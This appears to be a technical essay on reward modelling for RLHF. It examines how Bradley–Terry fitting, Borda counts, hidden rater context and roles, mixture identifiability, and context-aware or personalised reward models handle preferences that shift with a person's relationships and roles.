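Redescribing the options can restore a ranking too easily. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but has odd feelings about particular pairs of shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can remove this cycle by claiming that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, and putting one at the top of his ranking and the other at the bottom. Anyone can remove any cycle this way, so requiring a transitive ranking no longer rules out any preferences. Broome himself raised this problem. Raiffa had complained about a similar move in 1968, writing that "no longer is zero the same as zero" when theorists distinguish winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it.

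Bhattacharyya and his co-authors examine the extreme case, in which each option's description includes the whole menu it comes from. No two menus then have an option in common, so violating any of the usual consistency conditions is logically impossible.

A fuller description of the options can make the Bradley–Terry model impossible to test. If three answers have one score each, there are two independent gaps between the scores, and they have to account for three frequencies: A against B, B against C and A against C. The model can therefore fail to fit the data. If "A against B" and "A against C" have separate scores, there are three gaps for three frequencies, and the model fits any data perfectly, including the choices of a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With ten answers there are 45 pairs, and the redescription raises the number of gaps from nine to 45. A perfect fit would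 then be no evidence of a ranking, and the scores would not predict the choice for a pair that nobody had compared.

Baccelli and Mongin also object to sensible redescriptions. After the split, the one-apple basket is no longer a smaller version of the two-apple basket, so the condition that the guest seemed to break doesn't apply to her. The condition is compatible with her choices but doesn't explain them. They would want the condition and the new description together to imply that she leaves the apple. They find that redescription achieves little of this in Sen's cases, and conclude that sooner or later one has to defend either the principle or the choices that break it.

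### Limits on splitting an option

Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice might pass this test, though being offered alongside Volkswagen presumably wouldn't. But Filipović varies the story so that Maurice would feel silly turning down a mountain trip and then watching a documentary about mountains at home. It is hard to say whether that feeling justifies a preference without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is rational, which the test was supposed to settle.

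The difficulty is greater for relational wants. Under Broome's test, the daughter's moving abroad against her parents' expectations differs from moving with their blessing only if parents' expectations can justify a preference. Someone who thinks adults should ignore those expectations would have to call her inconsistent, while someone who thinks they create a real claim would call her consistent. The test keeps the consistency requirement from being empty, but the resulting ranking depends on a moral judgement that a record of her choices does not contain.

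The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason for a choice may not be the chooser's actual reason. A guest might leave the single apple because she thinks it is bruised. Dreier would look instead at people's actual preferences, including those between options they could never choose between. If Maurice's ranking is transitive, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it and say what he would prefer. Baccelli and Mongin think a test based on actual preferences is the best of the three they review, although it is hard to check in complicated cases.

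Filipović replies that Herb could pass Dreier's test too, by reporting suitably odd preferences about imaginary choices. This reply matters to a philosopher judging whether Herb is rational, but a developer who only wants to predict his choices can accept his distinctions as they are. The developer would still have to ask Herb about those distinctions, because a record of comparisons doesn't include them.

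Another response is that decision theory doesn't have to choose a description. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that the standard theory presupposes a description that already includes everything relevant to the person. On that view, the daughter has a fixed ranking if she has one under the full description. That may be a good defence of the theory, but a developer can't assume the same of training data, which contain only what someone decided to write down.

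A more useful limit is to add detail only when it predicts something new. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) explains a person's choices by which properties of the options motivate that person. Context can change which properties the person attends to, as when a question's wording brings price to mind, or it can be part of a property, as with "conforms to the norm here". The paper's earlier version, *Reason-based Rationalization*, adds that properties can recombine, which makes it possible to predict choices in unobserved contexts.

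If the guest leaves an item because it is the last of its kind, she should leave the last pear and the last biscuit too. If she takes the last pear, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The description "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" yields no such prediction about a fourth company's shares. But describing options by their properties limits what a theory can explain only while the list of properties stays short. A theorist who can add a property, or change which ones matter, after every surprising choice can again explain anything.

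### Counting the rankings

One can also give up on a single ranking and count how many are needed to explain a person's choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) treats a set of choices as explained if each one is the best available option under at least one of several orderings. The restaurant diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler point out that such an explanation amounts to adding the state of the world to the description of each option, so it is another form of redescription.

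Without a limit on their number, multiple orderings explain as little as unlimited redescription, because a separate ordering with each option at the top can account for any choice after the fact. Kalai and his co-authors therefore look for the smallest number of orderings that can explain a person's choices. They prove that a person choosing from subsets of N options never needs more than N − 1 orderings, and that as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer orderings could explain falls towards zero. If someone's choices among 20 options need only two orderings, those choices have a structure that arbitrary choices would almost never have.

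The number of orderings can still overstate how complicated a person's behavior is. If she always takes the second-largest slice, explaining her choices among N slices requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up. That makes four orderings for 16 slices, although a short sentence describes what she does. The authors call their approach crude and agree with Sen that if the description of the options leaves out a motive, it is better to correct the description.

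The daughter's case is similar. Under the guilt formula, her ranking of the same three options changes three times as her parents' expectations rise.

| Units of care her parents expect | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Abroad, nearby city, staying |
| 2.5 to 4 | Nearby city, abroad, staying |
| 4 to 4.5 | Nearby city, staying, abroad |
| Above 4.5 | Staying, nearby city, abroad |

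One formula produces all four of her orderings and also predicts what she would choose under parental expectations she has never faced, so the four orderings need not mean that she has no settled preferences. In her case, redescribing the options is a real explanation, provided that somebody knows what she thinks her parents expect.

### What a reward model would have to record

A reward model can take any text as input, so developers can include the context with the prompt. If c stands for the context, the formula becomes

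P(A chosen over B in c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

A sufficiently flexible model could learn all four of the daughter's orderings this way. Bradley–Terry is mathematically compatible with preferences that depend on a role or on other people's expectations, and to that extent the defenders of a fixed ranking are right.

But they have shown only that some description would restore the ranking, and that description has to be in a reward model's data. If nobody recorded whether the brother had moved away, two comparisons that differ only in this respect will look the same. When raters then reverse their choices, a developer can't tell which assumption failed. Bhattacharyya and his co-authors explain that an apparent inconsistency counts against the combined claim that the options include everything the person cares about and that she chooses coherently, so either part could be false. They add that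 an observer can never be certain of having included every concern. They see this as support for Sen, since a theorist has to know about the norm before redescribing the apples.

Recording everything would bring back the triviality problem. If the context includes the rater's name, the date, her mood and who was in the room, every comparison has its own context, and no choice could contradict another. The reward model could then learn only by treating some contexts as alike. Developers would have to decide which differences matter, such as whether the user's brother lives near their parents, and which they can ignore, such as the day of the week. That decision determines how informative it is to claim that raters have one ranking across contexts.

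### Scores from different contexts

Even a complete record does not determine how scores in one context compare with scores in another. As with separate prompts, comparisons fix only the differences between scores within each context, so adding a different constant to all the scores in each context does not change the fit. The table gives two sets of scores that fit the daughter's choices equally well. The second set adds 3 to every score in the context where her parents expect 5 units of care.

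| Option | Parents expect 2 (both sets) | Parents expect 5 (first set) | Parents expect 5 (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nearby city | 8.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Staying | 7 | 7 | 10 |

In the first set, her best option is worth 9 with undemanding parents and 7 with demanding ones, so she seems better off when they expect less. In the second, her best option is worth 10 with demanding parents, so she seems better off when they expect more. Both sets predict that she chooses to stay rather than move abroad 73.1% of the time when her parents expect 5 units. A trained network will produce a level for each context, but no comparison has tested whether that level is right.

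The same is true of roles. Suppose the woman who runs a company prefers answers that score 3 when she thinks as a sister and answers that score 1 when she thinks as a manager. The difference is not evidence that she fares better as a sister.

The gaps may not be comparable across roles either. A difference in value that produces a gap of 2 will produce a gap of only 1 if raters' judgements are twice as noisy, and the favourite's share of choices will fall from 88% to 73%. A smaller gap in one role might mean that the options differ less in value there, or only that raters found the role harder to judge.

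When developers train a language model with a drift penalty, the best attainable model gives the same advice under both sets of scores, because the constants cancel within each context when the probabilities of the answers are made to sum to 1. The constants matter when somebody averages scores over roles to report how well people are doing, or when a system can affect the context itself. For example, a chatbot might persuade the daughter that her parents expect 2 units instead of 5. This would raise the value of her best option from 7 to 9 under the first set of scores, but lower it from 10 to 9 under the second.

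Comparisons between whole situations could help to fix the constants. Baccelli discusses a case from Sen in which a man fasts when food is plentiful but eats the little there is when food is scarce, because going without would then not be his own choice. Baccelli suggests that the man would choose plenty over scarcity if offered both, even though he would eat nothing when food was plentiful. Developers could likewise ask the daughter whether she would rather have parents who expect more of her or less. Comparisons between roles are less clear, because the answer may depend on which role the person is in when asked. The woman who runs the company might answer differently at a family dinner than at a board meeting if asked whether she would rather act as a sister or as a manager.

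## What training does when the relationship is not recorded

A reward model trained without the context of each comparison still gives every answer a score. That score blends what raters wanted in different contexts, and the blend depends on how often each context came up during data collection.

### One rater in two roles

Take a rater who works in recruitment and has ageing parents. Some comparisons put her in mind of her job and others of her family. When she thinks as a professional, she prefers answer A, which favours the user's ambitions, with probability 0.9. When she thinks as a daughter, she prefers it with probability 0.2. These probabilities correspond to the following gaps between the scores of A and B:

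as a professional: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

as a daughter: ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

The dataset doesn't contain her role, so the reward model fits one reward gap to all her comparisons. If she judges half of them in each role, she picks A 55% of the time, and the fitted gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. A developer would conclude that she hardly cares which answer the user gets, although she has a clear preference in both roles.

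If only 30% of her comparisons are professional, she picks A 41% of the time and the gap becomes −0.36. B now ranks above A, even though her preferences in each role have not changed. The order flips when the professional share falls below three sevenths, or about 43%. That share could depend on something unrelated to the question, such as whether she rates at the office or at her parents' house.

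A model given her role could predict 85% of her choices in the half-and-half case, because she takes her usual side 90% of the time as a professional and 80% as a daughter. Without the role, no model can predict more than 55%.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is ahead. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the drift penalty is β = 0.1. The best attainable model then gives answer A 88% of the time if half of the comparisons were professional, but only 3% if 30% were. In both cases, it gives the same advice whether the person asks as a professional or as a daughter.

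### A circle made of consistent rankings

Now add answer C, the list of practical questions, and a third role. As a manager, the rater has seen people accept jobs too quickly. She ranks the answers as follows, without any noise:

as a professional: A ≻ B ≻ C

as a daughter: B ≻ C ≻ A

as a manager: C ≻ A ≻ B

If the roles are equally frequent, A beats B in two thirds of comparisons, B beats C in two thirds and C beats A in two thirds. The best fit gives A, B and C equal scores, as it did for the rater who compared answers on candour, warmth and practicality. Someone who tossed a coin would get the same scores, although this rater always follows a firm ranking in each role.

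*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assigns the same three rankings to three equal groups of people, one to each group. This is the Condorcet paradox, in which every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority's choices form a circle. The paper cites a finding that with only three raters, the probability of at least one circle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

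The three scores are no longer tied when one role is more common than the others. If 40% of her comparisons are professional and the other two roles account for 30% each, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The fitted model ranks A first, B second and C last, which is her professional ranking, even though she picks C over A more often than not.

### Why the fitted order is a Borda count

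A general result explains that order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects raters' feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions she was following. The paper writes the value of an answer as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, and analyzes what happens when developers still fit a single score to each answer.

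They prove that the fitted scores put answers in the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it. For reward models, it amounts to

Borda count of A = the average, over all other answers X, of P(A chosen over X)

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates against the others have the same sum as its win rates in the data. If A won more often than the model predicted, raising A's score would reduce the loss, so the fit could still improve. An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so an answer with a higher total in the data must get a higher score. In the example with unequal roles, the totals are 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C.

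The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which raters compare every pair equally often and the order of the answers on the screen makes no difference. It also assumes the model can give any answer any score, with at most a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. They learn from a limited number of comparisons, and raising one answer's score in a neural network also changes the scores of similarly worded answers. The theorem is best read as describing the goal of training, and it covers only the order of the scores.

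Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and to data in which some answers appear more often than others. Wins against common rivals then count for more. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user score three answers:

| Answer | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
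| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

DPO ranks y₂ above y₁ if y₃ makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but y₁ above y₂ if y₃ makes up 4%. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences have, because y₁ does better against y₃ than y₂ does. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change either ranking, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

### When the count differs from average benefit

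Developers who maximise an average score might hope that it reflects how much people benefit on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how it can fail to, with the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose 1 unit of benefit each if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the remaining 20% gain 10 units each. The average effect of mentioning it is

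0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

But 80% of comparisons go against the grant, so the fitted model gives it the lower score. A comparison records which answer a person chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this omission can be good, since a system that catered to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The same thing can happen with the rater who has two roles. If 40% of her comparisons are professional, she picks A 48% of the time, so the model ranks B first, although her average gap slightly favours A (0.4 × 2.20 − 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.05). Averaging the gaps treats a point of score as worth the same in both roles, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

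Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order if hidden context adds an independent random amount to the value of each answer, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for all of them. This reasonably describes a rater who misreads answers at random. It doesn't describe roles, because thinking as a daughter lowers the value of A and raises the value of B at the same time.

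Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is still the natural target when one system has to serve everyone. They show that only a weighted sum of the types' scores produces a ranking that doesn't depend on the arbitrary level of each type's scores. Under a rule such as maximising the score of the worst-off type, the ranking would depend on those levels.

No method can reliably learn the order of average scores from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove this by diluting a group of raters. They add indifferent raters until the original group is one in a thousand, and make its preferences a thousand times stronger. The average score of every answer stays the same, but 999 comparisons in 1,000 are now coin tosses. A second group with the opposite average ranking, diluted in the same way, would produce almost identical data. Similarly, if a rater seldom thinks as a daughter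 but cares a great deal when she does, her comparisons can't show how much weight that role deserves.

Averaging and Borda count can also favour different kinds of answer. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader, one that strongly prefers long summaries, one that strongly prefers short ones and one that slightly prefers medium ones. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average score, but DPO ranks them first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. To check that such cases are not contrived, the researchers used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The option that Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of each group, whereas averaging ranked "not at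 all likely" first. The researchers selected this question to illustrate the problem, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

### Pooling as an election

Because pooled training works like a vote, researchers have judged it by the standards of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) objects that the usual method treats raters as noisy observers of one shared truth, when they may legitimately disagree about values. It reports that Bradley–Terry fitting can break two basic rules if the reward model is linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The first rule is that if everyone ranks A above B, the fitted model should too. The second is that if some available reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the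 fitted model should rank answers the same way as that function. The first rule can fail because the weights that fit other comparisons may force B above A. A large neural network is more flexible, so this failure may be less common in practice.

Even when the model is free to choose any scores, it can rank another answer above the one a majority prefers. Suppose the rater ranks the answers A, B, C 60% of the time and B, C, A the other 40%. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to every other. Its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its count is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and the model ranks B first.

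Xiao and colleagues defend current practice against this criticism. They point out that in most datasets only one rater judges each pair, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. If each answer's total is then the number of rivals it beat, an answer that beat all of them ranks first. Where several raters have judged the same pair, they recommend replacing the raters' choices with the majority choice before training.

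This guarantees that the model's ranking is consistent with the recorded choices, but those choices may not reflect what the rater usually prefers. Suppose she picks A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. If she judges each pair once, on separate occasions, A wins both comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the other 64% of cases, A loses at least one recorded comparison, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the model ranks A first.

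Borda count also rewards tactical voting. A rater who wants A to win could pick C over B, even though she thinks C is worse, because that lowers B's total. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider this less pressing for reward models because the number of possible answers is so large. They also explain why voting theory doesn't transfer directly. Voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates, while each rater sees a tiny sample of an endless set of answers, and the model must score answers nobody has judged.

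Dai and Fleisig assume that each rater has fixed preferences, as most work on pooling does. A person whose preferences change with her role raises a different problem. An election must produce a single result, even though some voters lose, because a town can have only one mayor. But a chatbot can advise the same woman differently when she asks as a professional and when she asks as a daughter. Pooling her comparisons weighs her preferences in one role against those in the other to produce a single ranking that she may never need.

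### What pairs can't reveal about hidden groups

Developers can try to recover the missing groups from the comparisons by fitting a mixture, a model with several sets of scores and a share of the data for each. This works only if the mixture is identifiable, meaning that no other mixture would produce the same data.

With one pair of answers, it plainly isn't, since an equal mix of 0.9 and 0.2 gives A the same 55% win rate as an equal mix of 0.8 and 0.3. More answers help, but pairs omit which choices go together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four answers that fits the job-abroad case well. Let a and b be one-line versions of A and B. Everyone prefers the full answers to the one-line ones, and the raters could consist of either of these pairs of equal groups:

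first possibility: A ≻ B ≻ a ≻ b and B ≻ A ≻ b ≻ a

second possibility: A ≻ B ≻ b ≻ a and B ≻ A ≻ a ≻ b

In the first possibility, raters who favour the career in the full answers also favour it in the short ones. In the second, those raters favour the alternative in the short answers. Both possibilities produce the same results for every pair of answers and every ranking of three, so only rankings of all four can distinguish them.

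Li and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem about the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices under Luce's rule, first from all the answers and then from those that remain. With k groups, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer answers can't always identify the mixture, so guaranteeing a unique solution takes rankings of at least four answers for two groups and at least six for three. In a test on artificial data with three or four groups, a small language model trained on pairs did no better than chance at assigning comparisons to groups, but it could recover the groups when trained on longer rankings.

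Raheja and Pochhi's further claim, that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify hidden types of rater, is too strong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is generically identifiable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a 2026 review, calls a mixture strictly identifiable if the solution is unique for every possible set of scores, and generically identifiable if exceptions are allowed but are so rare that scores drawn at random would never hit one.

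Pairs can therefore reveal two groups in principle, but only if there are enough pairs. With n answers, each group has n − 1 unknown score gaps, and the groups' relative size is one more unknown. Four answers give seven unknowns but only six win rates. Five answers give nine unknowns and ten win rates, so raters would have to compare every pair among at least five answers to the same prompt. Most datasets have two answers per prompt. A reward model can combine evidence from different prompts, but it then relies on an assumption about which prompts are alike.

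Rankings help with roles because a rater usually produces a ranking in one sitting. If she stays in one role throughout, all the choices in her ranking reflect that role. In the three-role example, the full rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B would each appear a third of the time, even if nobody recorded her role. InstructGPT's raters did rank several answers at a time, but the training loss counted each pair separately, which discarded the information about which choices were made together.

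Even a successful mixture model does not label the groups it finds. One set of scores might belong to women thinking as daughters, to older raters or to people who read the instructions differently. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns researchers to interpret the fitted numbers very carefully.

### Differences between raters and within one rater

The pooled calculation is the same whether the 0.9 and the 0.2 come from two people or from one person in two roles. If the data include the rater's identity, the model can learn a separate gap for each of the two people, 2.20 for one and −1.39 for the other. For the person who switches roles, it still learns the pooled gap of 0.20, because all her comparisons have the same rater ID.

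Asking raters the same question twice does not solve the problem either. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average tendency to pick A. Letting raters abstain also reveals how often they have no preference, and repeating comparisons reveals how much they consistently differ from one another. The table shows what repeated comparisons would reveal about four groups of raters, each of which picks A 55% of the time.

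| Raters | Same rater makes the same choice twice | Two different raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| All are nearly indifferent and pick A 55% of the time | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 55% always pick A and 45% always pick B | 100% | 50.5% |
| Half always judge as professionals and half always as daughters | 75% | 50.5% |
| All switch at random between the two roles | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Repeats distinguish the middle two groups from the others, but raters who switch roles look exactly like raters who are nearly indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues assume that each rater has a stable type, so they treat any change between occasions as noise. Under their decision rule, developers personalise when raters persistently differ and average out the noise when they don't. If raters switch roles, the rule would average away preferences they hold firmly in each role.

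The timing of the repeat also matters. If a rater sees the same pair again after five minutes, she is probably still in the same role and will make the same choice 75% of the time. Following the rule, the developer would then personalise, fitting her a ranking that fails when she comes back in another role. Comparing quick repeats with delayed ones would be more informative. A fall in agreement from 75% to 50.5% would show that something about her changes between sittings, though it could be her mood and not her role.

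Developers can seldom run even the simpler test on existing data because, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used datasets rarely have the same rater judge the same output twice. In PluriHarms, however, raters judged pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 29% of 281 cases, one person's harm ratings for the two prompts differed by more than 15 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

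A change of role is unlikely to explain that kind of inconsistency, and the study didn't record what role anyone had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or nothing about how inconsistent they were, so recording more about who raters are would probably not explain why they change their minds.

### When the prompt states the relationship

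Many prompts do mention a relationship, as when a user writes that her father has had a stroke or asks what she owes him as his daughter. Under Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition, anything the model can read in the prompt is not hidden, so the Borda result applies to each prompt separately.

This is enough if the prompt contains everything the rater's choice depended on, if similar prompts occur often enough in training for the model to learn the difference, and if users include the same information when they ask for advice. A question such as "As a manager, how do I tell my brother he didn't get the job?" may well qualify, because it names both roles and raters can judge the answers by those roles regardless of their own family relationships.

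The reply fails when the rater's own role affects her choice, because the prompt describes only the user's role. A recruiter with ageing parents can read the message about the father's stroke and still judge the answers as a recruiter. Suppose she thinks as a daughter 80% of the time when a prompt mentions parents and 20% of the time when it doesn't. She will then pick A in 34% of comparisons that mention parents and 76% of the others, which gives reward gaps of −0.66 and 1.15. The model learns to score the answers differently when a prompt mentions parents, but both gaps are only about half the size they would be if the data recorded her role.

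An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues comes close to testing this. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters were told to pick the more helpful and honest answer for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The reward model's training data didn't include the instruction, although a harmful request in the prompt would often have been a clue. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

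| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On ordinary requests, the combined model did nearly as well as the one trained only on helpfulness, so losing the instruction did little harm there. On jailbreaks, where the two instructions favour opposite answers, it preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The researchers compared scores for pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot on them, so the figure doesn't show how often such a chatbot would comply. But it suggests that clues in the prompt are least reliable when the roles or instructions conflict.

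If a prompt gives no clue, the trained model falls back on the mix of roles that raters had in mind when they judged similar prompts. It may also pick up incidental clues. If formal wording tends to make raters think as professionals, a woman who writes formally about her parents could get career advice.

The raters' mix of roles may also differ from the users'. Suppose raters do most of their work at the office and judge 80% of comparisons about jobs abroad as professionals. Overall, they pick A 76% of the time, and with β = 0.1 the best attainable model gives A rather than B at odds of about 100,000 to 1. If most users later ask the question as sons and daughters, and would choose B four times in five, the model will still tell nearly all of them to take the job. A user could add that she is asking as a daughter, but this would help only if raters had judged prompts like hers as daughters.

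## Reward models that take context and role as inputs

The rater judges some answers as a professional and others as a daughter, but the dataset doesn't record her role, so the reward model gives each answer a single score that blends both roles. Developers could record the role, infer something like it from her other choices, fit several rankings without knowing which one applies to a given comparison, or stop using scores. In the table, c is a recorded context, z is a short list of numbers inferred from one rater's choices, and wₖ is the share of choices that follow ranking k.

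| Kind of model | Probability of choosing A over B | Assumption it drops | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit context | σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)) | Only the prompt and the answer affect the score | The context of each comparison |
| Latent variable | σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) | All raters share one score | Several comparisons by the same rater |
| Mixture | Σ wₖ σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)) | One ranking lies behind all the choices | Many comparisons among several answers, or longer rankings |
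| Partial order | 1, ½ or 0, before noise | A rater can rank any two answers | Rankings, grouped by rater or role |
| General preference model | P(A, B), learned directly | Scores can account for the choices | Comparisons that cover many pairs |

The first three keep the Bradley–Terry formula and change only what the score may depend on.

### Stating the context

The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow a distinction from Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that in many comparisons, perhaps most, raters make non-basic judgements, which a further fact about the user could reverse. They therefore split a reward model's task into finding the context and then scoring the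 answers in that context.

This split shows how much a wrong context costs. Write Δ(c) for the true gap between A and B in context c, and Δ̂(c) for the model's estimate of it. If the true context is c and the system guesses c′, then

error in the gap ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(c′)|

The first term is the error the model would make even in the right context, and the second comes from guessing the wrong context. The rater with two roles had true gaps of 2.20 as a professional and −1.39 as a daughter. Suppose the model estimates them as 2.0 and −1.2. If she asks as a daughter and the system identifies her role correctly, the error is 0.19. If the system treats her as a professional, the wrong guess adds 3.2 to the limit, for a total of 3.39, which in this case is also the actual error.

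Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 comparisons to test whether models use a stated context. In each comparison, only the context determines which answer is better. For example, when a student requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the answer about vitamins is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, but the one about sales is better if the student is preparing for a business competition. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate the dataset, and people who checked samples of it agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

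Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as the researchers intended. The table shows the results when they added three kinds of context. The small reward model had an advantage because it had trained on similar data.

| Context supplied | GPT-4 Turbo | Small reward model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion, such as using a formal tone | 90.1% | 98.5% |
| A scenario, such as the nutrition class | 74.8% | 96.2% |
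| A general profile of the user | 73.8% | 80.3% |

Both models did best when the context contained an explicit criterion. A role such as "daughter" is more like a profile than a criterion, because the model still has to infer what the role implies for the question. Models may also disregard a context that conflicts with their usual scores. When the researchers asked for bad examples and said that poor answers should score highly, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct still scored the better answer higher in 86.5% of comparisons on one benchmark.

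Pitis and colleagues also used real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Nobody had recorded the context, so GPT-4 guessed it from the prompt and the two answers. Adding the guessed context raised the small model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had picked, but the context it wrote may simply have revealed that choice, so the higher figure doesn't show how accurate the model would be in use. The small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the choice suggests that finding the context is a serious obstacle even for a model that can use it well.

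*EVALUESTEER* (2025) later tested reward models by giving them descriptions of users' values and preferred styles. Both kinds of information improved accuracy, but the best setting remained more than 25% below the oracle, the benchmark's upper reference point.

### Inferring who is choosing

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, learn about a rater from her choices and need no description of her. One program, the encoder, reads several of her comparisons and estimates a range of likely values for z. A second program scores new answers given z. The researchers train the two programs together with a loss of the form

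loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + penalty

The penalty grows as the encoder's estimates move away from a standard distribution, which makes the encoder less likely to assign a rater an unusual z based on little evidence. The only information the method needs beyond ordinary training data is which comparisons came from the same rater. Poddar and colleagues report that it did 10 to 25% better than existing methods on language tasks where users had conflicting preferences.

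Poddar and colleagues also found that score gaps from different contexts may not be comparable. Because choices don't reveal the scale of a rater's scores, the model can learn a wide range of scores for one user and a narrow range for another. Reinforcement learning will then give more weight to the first user's preferences. They limit this problem by rescaling the scores with a classifier that predicts which answer wins, so that every user's scores fall within the same bounds.

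Several later papers use a rater's past choices in other ways. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) extends the method of Poddar and colleagues to general preference data, using language models to turn the text of past comparisons and new answers into numbers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's comparisons into a reference set and a target set. The model infers the user's preferences from the reference set and applies them to the target set. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, a few comparisons by one type of person as input. The transformer then predicts that type's next choice without further training.

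*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) makes the personal part of the score easy to inspect. The score that user u gives to answer y to prompt x is

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e(x, y) represents the prompt and answer as numbers, and V turns them into features that all users share. The weights w̄ are common to the population, and δᵤ is user u's deviation from them. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves a single population score, so developers can measure how much the personal terms add. They could add a term for role in the same way.

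These methods let people differ from one another, but they normally give each person one z or one δ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that research on disagreement has concentrated on stable differences between raters, although the same rater may judge differently under different conditions. If a rater makes comparisons in two roles, an encoder that reads both sets will produce a z somewhere between the two roles.

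Developers could instead infer a separate z for each sitting. Suppose the rater is equally likely to be in either role and compares three pairs of career-minded and family-minded answers in one sitting. She would pick the career-minded answer all three times with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 as a professional and 0.2³ = 0.008 as a daughter. If she does, the probability that she is thinking as a professional is 0.729/0.737, or 99%. The same three choices would be much weaker evidence of her role if her roles differed less or if she switched roles halfway through.

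### Several rankings, or an incomplete one

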